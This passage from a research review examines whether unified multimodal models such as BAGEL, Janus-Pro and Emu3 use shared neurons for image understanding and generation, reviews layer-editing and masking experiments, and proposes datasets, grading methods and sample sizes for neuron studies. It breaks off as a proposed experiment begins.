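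Changing a neuron's output direction may also be more effective than changing how strongly it acts. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that a small rotation of a whole layer of attention neurons clearly altered generated cats, and concludes that concepts depend more on the neurons' directions than on their magnitudes. Rotating each neuron independently badly damaged the images, so the neurons' directions relative to one another matter too. If this also holds for feed-forward neurons, steering by multiplication could miss neurons that editing output directions would reveal.

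Papers in this literature don't always use "neuron" in the usual sense. Li and colleagues use "Unit Neuron" for an entire linear module, which can contain thousands of ordinary neurons. In *OrthoEraser* (2026), the "sensitive neurons" are features of a sparse autoencoder.

For generators that predict discrete codes, the closest work is coarser than neuron-level analysis. In *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied models that first draw a picture at low resolution and then add detail at larger scales. They measured how strongly the words for a concept influence each combination of layer, scale and position in the picture. They then replaced the prompt with a neutral one, such as "a person" for "The Batman", at the 5% of combinations with the highest scores.

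Changing the information that reaches a position through attention reduced nudity detections in the image generator Infinity-8B from 211 to 55 across 4,703 prompts. It also made ordinary images worse, raising FID (an image-quality score where lower is better) from 29.32 to 52.42. This intervention can show when and where a concept enters the image, but not which feed-forward neurons then process it.

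## Do understanding and generation share internal components in one model?

A model that answers questions about dogs and also draws them could use the same neurons for both tasks or different ones. No published study seems to have masked the neurons for one concept in such a model and measured performance on both tasks. Most of the evidence concerns larger units, such as layers, attention patterns and directions in the residual stream.

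There are three main possibilities. Suppose a researcher selects "dog" neurons while a model answers questions about photographs of dogs, then deactivates them while the model draws.

| Prediction | Expected effect on drawings |
|---|---|
| One shared set of concept neurons | dogs disappear from drawings about as often as from answers |
| Separate sets joined through attention | drawings barely change, unless the researcher also blocks attention between the two kinds of token |
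| Sharing only at certain depths | dogs disappear only if the mask covers the right layers |

The first prediction can hold only partly in BAGEL, because understanding and generation can share neurons only in the understanding expert, mainly when processing the prompt text. All three predictions remain possible in Janus-Pro and Emu3, which have no separate experts.

Earlier results suggest partial sharing. In GILL, the neurons that NAM linked to words partly overlapped with those it linked to pictures, and in other studies some emotion neurons affected responses to both voices and faces. But GILL generates images with a separate diffusion model, and the emotion studies compared two kinds of input rather than understanding and generation.

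### Which neurons does each task use most?

*Understanding and Harnessing Sparsity in Unified Multimodal Models* compares the two tasks at the level of neurons. It scores each neuron in the understanding component by its average activation size times the length of its output direction:

s(n) = average of |hₙ| × ‖dₙ‖

The researchers compared the top half of the neurons for understanding with the top half for generation, and described the overlap as relatively low. Two random halves would share about half their neurons, so the overlap would show that the tasks favour different neurons only if it were clearly below half.

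Understanding and generation tasks also differ in their inputs. A question about a picture comes with image features, while a request for a drawing may contain only text. Neurons that respond to image features will rank high for the question and low for the drawing request, even if both tasks use the same neurons for the word "dog". Scoring only the text tokens, with the same words in both prompts, would make the comparison fairer.

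Removing whole layers gave a clearer result. With half the layers of its understanding component removed, BAGEL still scored well on GenEval, which checks whether generated images contain what the prompt asked for. But removing half of the feed-forward layers cut its perception score on MME, a set of questions about images, from 1,684.8 to 304.5. Generating images therefore seems to require only part of what answering questions about them requires. This is evidence against complete sharing, but we can infer little from it about individual concepts.

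### Teaching a model an object through one task

Qiu and colleagues tested whether understanding and generation share components in BAGEL by teaching it the made-up names of 56 unfamiliar 3D objects, which they rendered as images. They trained small adapters, which adjust the model's existing weights, on either drawing or captioning the objects, then tested the model on the other task. This experiment measures sharing across groups of weights rather than individual neurons.

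| Training | Picks the right name from four | Draws the right object |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.243 | 0.039 |
| Drawing only | 0.520 | 0.653 |
| Captioning only | 0.989 | 0.360 |
| Captioning only, attention weights | 0.984 | 0.078 |
| Captioning only, feed-forward weights | 0.991 | 0.339 |

A drawing counts as correct if an image encoder matches it to the right object out of 24, so guessing would score about 0.04. Knowledge transferred from understanding to generation and from generation to understanding, which is evidence against the two using completely separate sets of components.

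The transfer from drawing to naming was limited, though. Training on drawing taught the model to match a name to a picture but not to recall the name. When the model had to produce a name without seeing any options, its accuracy was 0.141 both before and after training on drawing, while training on captions raised it to 0.938.

The last two rows are the most relevant to neuron-level analysis. Changing only the attention weights taught BAGEL to pick the names almost perfectly but barely taught it to draw the objects, while changing only the feed-forward weights taught it to do both. Neurons are part of the feed-forward layers, so this result is encouraging for a search for shared concept neurons. However, the adapters changed whole layers, so the result can't show how many neurons were involved.

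Drawing also needed more of the shared weights than naming did. When Qiu and colleagues moved three-quarters of the adapters' capacity to the generation expert, naming stayed perfect but drawing accuracy fell from 0.531 to 0.242. A mask just large enough to ruin naming might therefore miss some of what drawing uses.

### The layers where a concept becomes usable for drawing

To find where in the network this sharing occurs, Qiu and colleagues edited the model's vector for each made-up name at one layer at a time, without changing any weights. Leaving out the details of averaging, the edit is:

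t′ = t̄ + ‖t − t̄‖ × v̂

Here t is the vector for the name, and t̄ is the average vector of the eight names in its group. The unit vector v̂ gives the direction in which images of the object differ from images of the group as a whole. The edit keeps the length of the name's deviation from the average, t − t̄, but changes its direction to v̂. If the deviation is (3, 4), with length 5, and v̂ is (1, 0), the new deviation is (5, 0).

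They also trained adapters to produce the same alignment at a chosen layer. The table shows how often BAGEL then drew the right object.

| Layer (of 0 to 27) | Activation edit | Adapter training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.323 | not tested |
| 3 | 0.528 | 0.602 |
| 7 | 0.584 | 0.769 |
| 10 | 0.366 | 0.800 |
| 14 | 0.040 | 0.808 |
| 21 | 0.033 | 0.352 |
| 27 | 0.039 | 0.115 |

The activation edit worked best at layer 7 and had no effect from layer 14 onwards. In a control at layer 3, each name received the direction of a different object, and accuracy fell to zero. The effect therefore depends on the direction and not just on the size of the change.

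BAGEL's design suggests an explanation. Image tokens attend to the name in each layer, so an edit at layer 14 cannot change the information they received in earlier layers. If they receive the object's identity in the first half of the network, the edit comes too late to change it. This would combine the second and third predictions, with attention carrying the concept from one expert to the other at certain depths.

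Adapter training can change weights in any layer before layer 14, where alignment is measured. The useful change may therefore occur well before layer 14, so the adapter results don't show that sharing continues that far.

The experiment shows in which layers adding a concept is enough to make the model draw it. Removing a concept could work differently, because the model might need information about dogs in both early and late layers. A neuron study could test this by masking "dog" neurons at the prompt's text tokens, either in layers 3 to 10 or in layers 14 to 27. If the window also applies to familiar concepts, the early mask should remove more dogs from drawings than the late one.

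### BAGEL, Janus-Pro and the format of images

Qiu and colleagues repeated the activation edit on Janus-Pro-1B and found a similar window. The model's accuracy rose from 0.052 without the edit to a peak of 0.583 about an eighth of the way through the network. BAGEL's peak came a little over a quarter of the way through. In both models the effect had largely disappeared by the halfway point.

Janus-Pro transferred less knowledge between tasks than BAGEL did, even though its tasks share more of the backbone's weights. Qiu and colleagues measured transfer as the improvement on the untrained task divided by the improvement from training on that task directly.

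| Model | From drawing to naming | From naming to drawing |
|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 0.539 | 0.924 |
| Janus-Pro | 0.291 | 0.473 |

This comparison used 12 objects per model, so the figures for BAGEL differ from those in the larger experiment. BAGEL is also several times larger than the version of Janus-Pro in the comparison, which could explain some of the gap. Still, two tasks that share more weights don't necessarily share more knowledge.

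In two other models, Lumina-DiMOO and Omni-Diffusion, the edit had no clear effect at any depth when its direction was taken from images. The editing procedure worked in these models, because turning a made-up name towards a real word such as "elephant" did change the drawings.

Qiu and colleagues attribute this to how the models represent input images. BAGEL and Janus-Pro use encoders that describe what an image contains, while the other two use codes designed to reconstruct it. A code that helps rebuild a patch of fur need not be close to the word "dog". The explanation is plausible, but the two pairs of models also differ in how they generate images. Training one architecture twice, once with each kind of encoder, would be a better test.

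This implies that passing all tokens through the same feed-forward layers is not enough to make understanding and generation share neurons. Lumina-DiMOO uses a single vocabulary for images and text, yet its image representations could not be used to define a new word. A mask of "dog" neurons selected using input images might therefore not affect how the model draws dogs.

### What each training recipe costs

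Qiu and colleagues also measured how much each way of teaching BAGEL the new objects harmed its general ability to generate images. They used GenEval prompts that didn't mention those objects and replaced the standard object detector with a different one, so the scores are comparable only with each other.

| Recipe | Steps (with image-generation loss) | GenEval | Draws the right object |
|---|---|---|---|
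| No change | 0 | 0.681 | 0.036 |
| Activation edit at layer 3 | 0 | 0.681 | 0.930 |
| Alignment at layer 14 | 480 (0) | 0.680 | 0.930 |
| Captioning, feed-forward weights only | 1,600 (0) | 0.680 | 0.445 |
| Captioning, then drawing | 1,760 (160) | 0.680 | 0.891 |
| Alignment at layer 14 with drawing | 480 (480) | 0.638 | 0.953 |
| Captioning and drawing together | 640 (640) | 0.692 | 0.820 |
| Drawing only | 960 (960) | 0.401 | 0.922 |

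Training only on drawing lowered the GenEval score by 41%, while alignment taught the objects about as well and lowered it by only 0.1%. Most of the drop from drawing-only training was on prompts with two objects or a specified position. The model had trained on isolated objects and became worse at combining them.

Qiu and colleagues blame the image-generation loss for the damage, but their results suggest it is only part of the cause. Training on captioning and image generation together used that loss at all 640 steps, yet slightly raised the GenEval score. Training on captions may have protected the shared weights, or the damage may appear only after more steps.

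The researchers measured these losses on the group of eight objects they first used to develop their tests. The layer 3 edit scored 0.930 on that group but averaged 0.528 over all seven groups, so the recipes may work less well on other objects.

The activation edit is the most useful method for studying neurons because it doesn't change the weights. A researcher could compare the same neurons before and after adding the concept, whereas 960 steps of training on image generation may change what many of them do.

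### How image information reaches text

The evidence so far mainly concerns how information gets from a name to a drawing. *The Narrow Gate* (Serra, Ortu and colleagues, 2024) studies how it travels in the other direction, from an image to the text of an answer. The paper compares models trained from scratch to generate text and images (Chameleon and Emu3) with models built on an existing language model. Two of the latter, Janus and VILA-U, also generate images, while LLaVA-OneVision and Pixtral generate only text.

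In Chameleon and Emu3, much of the information passed through a single token, the marker that ends the image. The test for this blocked text tokens from attending either to the marker or to the image tokens before it.

| Model and task | Normal | Marker blocked | Image tokens blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B, questions | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Chameleon-7B, captions | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
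| Emu3, questions | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Emu3, captions | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, questions | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, captions | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |

Chameleon's captions depended almost entirely on the marker, while LLaVA's didn't depend on it at all. Emu3 is a weaker case than the paper suggests, because blocking the image tokens harmed its question answering more than blocking the marker did.

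Serra and colleagues then replaced the marker's vector with the one from a picture of a different animal. This made the second animal the more likely answer in about 90% of cases in Chameleon and 75% in Emu3.

Image and text vectors also stayed apart throughout Chameleon and Emu3. When the researchers grouped similar vectors, each group contained only image vectors or only text vectors. In the other models, the two mixed in late layers. The separation in Chameleon and Emu3 fits the prediction of separate sets of neurons joined through attention, but it doesn't prove it, since vectors in different regions can still activate the same neuron.

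Janus and VILA-U generate images but don't have this bottleneck, so generating images is not enough to create it. Serra and colleagues suggest that training from scratch and using low-level image codes also contribute. Chameleon and Emu3 have both features, so comparing the models cannot separate their effects. After further training with the marker hidden, both captions and answers depended much less on it, which shows that the architecture doesn't require the bottleneck.

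This result matters for MINER, which would count the marker as a "special" token rather than an image token. In Chameleon, the ordinary image tokens gradually lose information about the object after layer 10. A search for "dog" neurons in late layers that scored only those tokens could miss the relevant neurons, because they would be active at the marker.

### Information a model holds but doesn't use

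Cho and Park's experiments showed that a model can hold information without using it. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in BAGEL using text-only problems. Some problems could be pictured spatially, such as following directions on a grid, while others required only logic.

For each model they computed a direction from the difference between its average text and image vectors, then removed some or all of that direction from every token:

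v = (μ_text − μ_image) / ‖μ_text − μ_image‖

h′ = h − α(h · v)v

Setting α = 1 removes v completely. In Chameleon-7B, doing this at layer 5 lowered accuracy on the grid problems by 27.6 points and raised it on logic problems by 5.6 points.

For BAGEL, Zhang and colleagues computed one direction from image-generation tokens and another from image-understanding tokens, then halved each in layers 21 to 27. Halving the generation direction reduced performance on spatial problems by 16.8 points more than on logic problems. Halving the understanding direction reduced performance on spatial problems by 10.9 points less than on logic problems, but this difference was not statistically significant. Yet a simple classifier could read spatial information from the understanding direction with 0.73 accuracy.

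The understanding path might still spread useful information over several directions. Zhang and colleagues removed up to 32 directions at once, but performance on logic problems always fell at least as much as on spatial ones. They found information that the model might use for many purposes, but no set of directions that it used mainly for spatial problems.

Halving the generation direction also lowered BAGEL's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of written mathematics problems, by 53.6 points, so this direction was not purely spatial either.

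This result counts against a complete separation of understanding and generation. BAGEL processes text with its understanding expert, so a direction computed from image-generation tokens mattered for tokens that never enter the generation expert. It also appeared in late layers, well after the window for new objects. If the third prediction is right, the depth of sharing may depend on what is shared.

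In localisation, neurons with large activations need not be the important ones. Chameleon's direction at layer 5 accounted for only 0.14% of the variation in its vectors, yet removing it badly harmed spatial reasoning. BAGEL's understanding direction overlapped with the main components of its vectors but had no selective effect. Ranking neurons by mean or maximum activation would tend to favour those that write to directions like BAGEL's and miss those that write to directions like Chameleon's.

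Choosing neurons by how well they distinguish concepts doesn't solve the problem. In BAGEL, Qiu and colleagues found that knowledge usually transferred better between tasks when a name's vector was closer to the images of its object (rank correlation 0.68). But when they trained the match to be perfect after the last layer, transfer fell from 0.562 to 0.492.

### Does sharing help or interfere?

Researchers disagree about whether learning to generate images helps a model understand them. Qiu and colleagues summarise several earlier comparisons. Janus lost an average of 4.4 points on understanding tests when understanding and generation used the same image tokenizer, but lost nothing when they used separate encoders. MetaMorph gained 5.0 points from generation training when it also trained on one million understanding examples, but only 0.4 with seven million. UniMRG improved understanding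 more reliably by having the model generate depth and segmentation maps.

Such comparisons measure benchmark scores, so they can't show whether two tasks share neurons. A model might do better because it saw more images, even if the tasks used different components, or worse because the tasks compete for the same components.

Wu and colleagues tried to separate these effects. In their earlier comparison, one task suffered whenever input and generated image tokens used the same weights. Their third version processes input images with the language model's weights and uses a separate branch only for generated images. It scored 72.09 on reading text in images and 7.90 on image quality, close to the best result of the other designs on each. However, they also added an image-reconstruction task to its training, so the routing may not fully explain these scores.

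Understanding and generation tasks helped each other most clearly when they required the same knowledge. Wu and colleagues trained one model both to draw pictures from SVG code, which describes shapes, and to write the SVG code for a given picture. Training on both tasks raised the drawing score from 80.21 to 86.52 and the code-writing score from 80.64 to 81.70.

An experiment on geometry tested whether the benefit came simply from extra data. Learning to draw and edit diagrams raised accuracy on one test from 59.90 to 65.39, while learning to describe the same diagrams in words raised it to 63.56. On a second test, describing scored slightly higher than drawing (73.90 compared with 73.40). Drawing can therefore improve accuracy beyond the effect of extra data, but not consistently.

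Wu and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on each layer's image features. When all tokens shared the same weights, learning to generate images improved these features most in the early and middle layers. This is consistent with the two tasks sharing components in certain layers, but better features don't show that both tasks use the same neurons there.

*AIA* found that, across the layers of Emu3, Janus-Pro and BAGEL, attention from image tokens to text during image generation was negatively correlated with attention to image tokens during understanding. Layers with more attention between modalities in one task tended to have less in the other. Giving the two tasks more separate components didn't remove this negative correlation.

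This pattern supports the view that the tasks exchange information at different depths. It doesn't show that they use different neurons, because the same "dog" neuron could respond to information from an image in one task and from a word in the other.

The contrast may not be harmful either. The researchers trained Emu3 and Janus-Pro to follow the attention patterns of strong single-task models, which also differ between the tasks. Emu3 scored 0.67 on GenEval with this target, compared with 0.60 when trained on the same data without it. Its score on MMMU, a test of questions about images, was 35.7 with the target and 31.6 without it. Janus-Pro improved less. The researchers ask whether opposite patterns might be correct for a model that does both tasks.

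### Sparse autoencoders and shared concepts

A sparse autoencoder could show whether a model uses the same "dog" feature to understand images and to generate them, or a separate feature for each task. No published study seems to have used sparse autoencoders to compare the two tasks in a unified model such as BAGEL or Janus-Pro. The closest work examines encoders that represent images and text in a shared space but generate neither.

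*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) trained autoencoders on four such encoders, including CLIP and SigLIP, and scored each feature from 0 (active only on text) to 1 (active only on images). Standard autoencoders tended to learn separate features for the two modalities. A version that selects features one after another, each explaining part of what the previous ones left, learned many features with scores near 0.5. For a picture of a zebra and the words "a zebra in the savannah", the first features it selects could differ by modality, while later ones could represent the zebra in both.

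The number of shared features depends partly on the autoencoder. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) suggests one reason. It allows each concept to have one direction for images and another for text, whereas a standard autoencoder has one direction per feature and might need two features for the same concept. Finding separate "dog" features in BAGEL would therefore not prove that understanding and generation use separate concepts.

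## Which datasets would test the question?

Testing neurons in an any-to-any model requires data that cover the same concepts as inputs in every modality the model accepts and as outputs in every modality it generates. The study of emotion in faces and voices nearly met the input requirement, but it used only text answers. MINER's results show how much the choice of data can matter.

### How MINER's masks depended on its data

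Huang and colleagues wanted datasets with only images or only sound, but reported that none existed. They instead used COCO photographs, all with the same captioning instruction, and LibriSpeech and VocalSound recordings with similarly fixed instructions. They hoped this would minimise the influence of text.

A fixed instruction still adds text tokens to every captioning prompt, and they are the same tokens each time. A neuron that responds strongly to one word of the instruction gets a high text score from every prompt, so the text part of the mask reflects a single sentence rather than text in general. The questions in MSVD-QA varied from video to video, so a comparison between a captioning mask and an MSVD-QA mask reflects the difference in prompt variety as well as the difference between photographs and videos.

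Combining datasets may not average out such quirks. On average, Huang and colleagues' masks lowered the model's scores less when they were built from more datasets. Huang and colleagues say that adding datasets can improve a mask, meaning that scores fall further, and in some cases it did. For example, their most damaging mask for Qwen2-VL came from MSVD-QA and MMLU together.

| Datasets used to select the mask | Qwen2-VL, mean score | Qwen2-Audio, mean score |
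|---|---|---|
| No mask | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| One | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Two | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Three | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Four | 0.46 | not applicable |

Masks derived from more datasets did less damage in both models. This may be because the mask size is fixed, so neurons that matter for one dataset displace neurons that matter for another. Huang and colleagues suggest that some datasets may conflict and propose developing measures of dataset quality.

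A mask that does less damage may be at least as useful, since we learn little about modalities when the model fails at everything. Better data would show which abilities a mask harms and which it leaves intact.

### What the data must contain

The problems in earlier studies suggest six requirements.

| Requirement | Mistake it helps to prevent |
|---|---|
| The same concepts in every modality | treating a difference between dogs and speeches as a difference between images and sound |
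| Every modality pairing | treating a neuron that helps write text as one that processes sound |
| Instructions that are constant, or equally varied, in all pairings | selecting neurons for a repeated sentence |
| Separate items for finding and testing neurons | selecting neurons that matter only for particular examples |
| Unrelated concepts as controls | treating general damage as the loss of one concept |
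| Output that researchers can grade, with the target's region or time span marked | counting a ruined picture as a picture without a dog |

A concept must also be recognisable in each modality. "Red" is not visible in a depth map, and "thunder" has no clear outline in a photograph. "Dog", "train" and "violin" work better because people can see, hear and name them.

Even then, one modality may contain details that another leaves out. A caption might mention a dog without saying where it is. Ye and colleagues found that when MODUS generated several modalities separately from one caption, the results could show different scenes. A test of caption-to-image generation can therefore check whether the picture contains a dog, but it can check the dog's position only if the caption specifies it.

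The items used to select neurons and the items used to test them should come from different scenes. If a photograph of a dog helps select neurons, its depth map and caption should not appear in the test. Otherwise the neurons could respond to something peculiar to that scene, such as a striped sofa behind the dog.

Controls should include related concepts as well as unrelated ones. If a "dog" mask affects results for dogs but not for trains, its neurons could represent animals in general. Twenty concepts could be split into five groups of four, such as animals, vehicles and musical instruments, so that each concept has both kinds of control.

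### When a multimodal item needs only one modality

Any-to-any models can accept several modalities at once, so some test items should combine them. But a model given both a picture and a recording may not need both. Madvil, Bitton and Schwartz (2023) examined this problem in *Read, Look or Listen?* using TVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about television scenes. The version they used supplies video frames, subtitles and sound.

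The researchers divided annotators into three groups and gave each group only one of the three modalities. For each modality, five people answered each question, and a majority vote decided whether that modality was enough to answer it. After labelling 650 questions from *Friends*, they trained a classifier for each modality to extend the labels to the whole validation set.

To provide input for the classifiers, they ran a question-answering model on each question eight times, once for every combination of hidden and visible modalities. Each run gave a probability for each of the five answers, so each classifier received 40 numbers per question.

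People could answer an estimated 63% of the questions from the images alone, 61% from the subtitles alone and 62% from the sound alone. Almost 99% could be answered from at least one modality alone, more than 70% from two or more modalities separately, and more than 15% from any of the three.

These figures are approximate, because the classifiers were correct on only 74% to 81% of test questions from *Friends*. The human labels alone gave similar results, but lucky guesses could affect those too. If five people guess at random among five answers, at least three will choose the right one 5.8% of the time. With three modalities, about 16% of questions that require a combination of modalities would seem answerable from at least one alone.

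Questions that can be answered from either the picture or the sound can mislead a neuron study. Suppose a clip shows a barking dog, and a researcher deactivates the neurons the model uses to recognise barking. The model's answer may not change, because it can still identify the dog from the picture. The researcher might conclude that the neurons don't matter for sound, although they would matter if the picture were missing.

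Researchers can find items that need several modalities by giving people each modality alone, then all of them together. They should keep only the items that people fail with each modality alone but solve with the combination. Asking people whether an item looks answerable is not enough, because Madvil and colleagues found that 35% of the questions annotators marked as unsolvable were solvable.

Using only a model as the filter is risky too. An earlier automated analysis had suggested that TVQA favours text, but the human answers showed no substantial bias. MERLOT Reserve, the model that Madvil and colleagues studied, scored 69% with only subtitles and 57% with only images. A filter based on it would wrongly keep some questions that people could answer by looking carefully at the picture.

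Madvil and colleagues also collected 150 questions that require more than one modality to answer. MERLOT Reserve's accuracy was 41% on these, compared with 83% on the original validation set. A neuron study would therefore need to check that the model answers enough of them correctly before masking neurons.

The same filter can work for generation. For example, researchers could give a model a recording and a photograph, and ask it to draw the animal from the recording in the place shown in the photograph. They can grade the animal and the place separately because each depends on a different input. Masking neurons that help the model recognise animal sounds should make it draw the wrong animal but leave the place unchanged.

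### Which existing datasets come close?

No dataset examined here meets all six requirements, but several could supply parts of a test. *XModBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is one of the closest matches for multimodal input. It contains six versions of each of 10,220 questions, which differ in the modalities of the context and the answer options. In one version, a model receives audio of barking and chooses among four pictures.

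| Dataset | Modalities | How they correspond | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO with SpokenCOCO | images, text, speech | written and spoken captions for the same photograph | Creative Commons licence for COCO's annotations; Flickr's terms for its photographs |
| VGG-SS | video, sound, category names | picture and sound from the same clip | copyright remains with the owners of the videos |
| XModBench | images or video, sound, text | the same question in six versions | non-commercial research; no redistribution of copyrighted video or audio |
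| MODUS-Dataset | 15 modalities, without sound | labels and features from the same image | full release on Hugging Face; the image collections may have further terms |

COCO is a good starting point for text, images and speech because people have outlined objects from 80 categories in its photographs. SpokenCOCO adds recordings of people reading COCO's captions aloud. These recordings suit Dynin-Omni, which generates speech, but they add no independent information about the scene. They contain the word "dog" rather than barking, so they can't be used to test whether neurons respond to the sound of a dog.

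VGG-SS can supply the missing sounds. According to Wang and colleagues, it has about 5,000 clips in 200 categories, with a box around the source of each sound. That averages 25 clips per category, but a study that uses 100 items to find neurons and 150 to test them needs 250 per category. The parent collection, VGG-Sound, is much larger, but researchers would have to add the boxes.

URMP, a collection of ensemble performances that XModBench also uses, has a separate audio track for each instrument, so a researcher can tell which part of a recording comes from the violin even while a cello is playing. Bounding boxes don't separate sounds that overlap in time. URMP covers only musical instruments, but it would help check whether a method can find neurons for one source in a mixture.

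XModBench covers six combinations of modalities for the context and answer options, but the model always answers with just a letter, even when the options are pictures. The benchmark can help researchers find neurons for understanding several modalities, but it can't test whether those neurons affect the images or sound a model generates.

Performance also varies too much between tasks for the whole benchmark to be suitable. The table shows Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy on recognising objects, activities and scenes, and on judging positions and movement. Random guessing would score 25%.

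| Context → answer options | Recognition | Position and movement |
|---|---|---|
| Sound → text | 72.9% | 41.8% |
| Sound → pictures | 59.1% | 31.2% |
| Text → sound | 69.2% | 26.7% |
| Text → pictures | 91.2% | 34.4% |
| Pictures → sound | 68.5% | 28.6% |
| Pictures → text | 92.0% | 67.8% |

The recognition questions suit a neuron study because the model answers many of them correctly in every version. In several versions of the position questions, the model's accuracy is already close to chance, so masking neurons can hardly lower it.

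Some of the visual questions also contain text. The emotion questions use silent video with a transcript, and some language questions use pictures of written words. A neuron selected using these questions could respond to the words instead of the face or scene.

Wang and colleagues did check for another kind of leak by removing the context and leaving only the question and options. Accuracy was 25.1%, so the wording and options alone revealed almost nothing about the answer. A new dataset should include the same check.

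Wang and colleagues say they release annotations and derived features rather than copyrighted recordings. Neuron studies have to run the original pictures and recordings through the model, so researchers would need to get those from the underlying collections.

Of the four datasets, the MODUS-Dataset has the most extensive alignment across modalities. It contains about 29 million samples, each with an image and annotations such as a caption, a depth map, edges and object boxes. Because a sample's annotations all describe the same image, researchers can compare different pairs of modalities without changing the scene. The dataset has no audio, which Ye and colleagues leave to future work.

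Other models or automatic procedures produced most of the annotations. DepthAnything estimated depth, for example, and Marigold estimated surface normals (the directions that surfaces face). If Marigold gets the shape of a chair wrong and MODUS repeats the error, comparing the two would make MODUS look correct. These labels are useful for selecting neurons, but the final test should use measured or human-checked references wherever possible.

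MODUS was also trained on this dataset, so its results on the same images could reflect memorisation. Ye and colleagues checked that their image sources, SA-1B, JourneyDB and CC12M, did not directly overlap with their evaluation benchmarks. A neuron study would need the same separation between training and test data.

Researchers could run the same labelling models on COCO photographs. Ye and colleagues did not use COCO to construct their dataset, and COCO's outlines would show where each target object is. However, BAGEL's original training data or the question-answering data added during MODUS's training might include COCO images, so researchers would have to check for overlap.

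Existing generation benchmarks are more useful as a source of grading methods than as a complete dataset. Ye and colleagues note that most standard benchmarks centre on photographs or text. They evaluated MODUS on six standard tasks, including captioned image generation and depth estimation, and added a few less common pairings of input and output. MODUS's estimates of surface direction were off by an average of 20.02° when it started from a photograph and 29.51° when it started from a depth map. A neuron study must account for such differences, which exist before any neurons are masked.

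### Grading generated output

The simplest way to compare pairings is to check whether the output contains the requested concept. If the request is for a dog, a text answer should name one, an image detector should find one in the picture, and a sound classifier should recognise barking. For speech, researchers should grade the words and the voice separately.

These graders make mistakes at different rates, which can make one pairing look more sensitive to masking than another. Suppose a mask reduces the share of outputs that really contain a dog from 80% to 50%. The table shows the drop that two hypothetical graders would report.

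| Grader | Finds a dog when present | Finds a dog when absent | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image detector | 95% | 5% | 77% to 50% |
| Sound classifier | 70% | 20% | 60% to 45% |

The real change is 30 points in both cases, but the measured change is 27 points with the image detector and only 15 with the sound classifier. Researchers should have people label a sample of the outputs and use those labels to estimate each grader's errors. The sample should include masked outputs too, because a detector may behave differently on damaged pictures.

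The grader must be separate from the model under test. Ye and colleagues raised MODUS's GenEval score from 0.81 to 0.84 by having it generate four candidate images, then score them by locating the requested objects and answering questions about the images. Self-scoring works well for choosing an image, but not for measuring the damage a mask causes, because the mask could also impair the model's ability to judge its own output.

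A target region helps to distinguish the loss of a concept from general damage. If E is the error in a depth map, one measure is:

selective damage = (increase in E inside the target) − (increase in E outside it)

Suppose a "dog" mask raises the error from 0.07 to 0.20 inside the dog's outline and from 0.06 to 0.08 elsewhere. The selective damage is 0.13 − 0.02 = 0.11. If the error outside rises to 0.19 instead, the selective damage is zero, because the mask has raised the error by the same amount in both regions.

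This calculation works when the input determines the scene, as in photo-to-depth conversion. Many different pictures can fit the same caption, so there is no single correct picture to use as a reference. Researchers can instead generate a picture without a mask, segment the dog as NAM does, and generate another picture from the same starting noise with the mask applied. They can compare the changes inside and outside the dog's original outline.

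For sound, the marked span would show when the dog barks. If rain continues at the same time, researchers need separate tracks or a tool that can separate the two sounds. Grading the whole recording could show that the barking disappeared, but not whether the rest of the sound stayed intact.

### How many items would a study need?

For the nine pairings of text, images and sound, with 20 concepts, 100 items for finding neurons and 150 for testing them, the total is:

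9 × 20 × (100 + 150) = 45,000 items

The numbers 100 and 150 match those in the speech part of the emotion study by Zhao and colleagues. If each scene has text, an image and sound, the same 250 scenes per concept can supply all nine pairings, so 5,000 aligned scenes are enough.

Selecting neurons only from successful outputs requires more items. At 50% accuracy, a researcher would need about 200 attempts to get 100 successes, which would bring the total to 9 × 20 × (200 + 150) = 63,000 items.

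For the 225 pairings of MODUS's 15 modalities, the same design would require:

225 × 20 × 250 = 1,125,000 items

Collecting 5,000 scenes would still be manageable, but generating and grading so many outputs would be expensive, so researchers would have to sample the pairings. Each modality should appear equally often as an input and as an output, so that the results don't mainly reflect the easiest modalities.

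The number of test items determines how small an effect the study can detect. For accuracy p measured on n independent items, the standard error is:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

At 50% accuracy, this is 4.1 percentage points with 150 items and 2.0 with 600. Quadrupling the number of items halves the error.

Using the same items with and without the mask gives a more precise estimate of the change. If the mask turns b correct outputs into wrong ones and c wrong outputs into correct ones, the standard error of the change is:

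SE = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

Suppose that, among 150 items, 20 change from correct to incorrect (b) and 5 change from incorrect to correct (c). Accuracy falls by 10 percentage points, with a standard error of 3.2 points. Comparing two separate groups of 150 items would give a standard error of about 5.8 points at 50% accuracy.

A study with 20 concepts and nine pairings would have 180 results. If no mask had an effect, about nine results would pass a 5% significance test by chance. Researchers should therefore use an average over concepts as the main result and treat individual concepts as exploratory unless they correct for the number of tests.

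Falls in accuracy also need rescaling before researchers compare pairings. A suitable measure is the share of above-chance performance that the mask removes:

loss = (accuracy without mask − accuracy with mask) / (accuracy without mask − chance accuracy)

On XModBench's recognition questions, a 10-point drop in accuracy would remove 15% of Qwen2.5-Omni's above-chance performance in matching pictures to text, but 29% in matching sounds to pictures. For open-ended generation, researchers can estimate chance accuracy by checking how often a concept appears when the prompt doesn't ask for it.

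### A proposed experiment

The following design is an original proposal, not an established protocol. It tests whether neurons found in tasks that involve text can be used to predict a model's behavior when neither the input nor the requested output is text. Most existing neuron studies do not cover this case, which any-to-any generation includes.

Text, images and sound form nine input-output pairings, five of which include text. Researchers would use those five to find neurons and hold out the other four for testing.

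| Input | Text output | Image output | Sound output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | find neurons | find neurons | find neurons |
| Image | find neurons | hold out | hold out |
| Sound | find neurons | hold out | hold out |

The held-out pairings would still need a short written instruction, but it should never name the concept. For example, the model could hear barking and receive the instruction "Draw what you hear." Each phrasing should appear equally often with every concept.

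The experiment would then have five steps:

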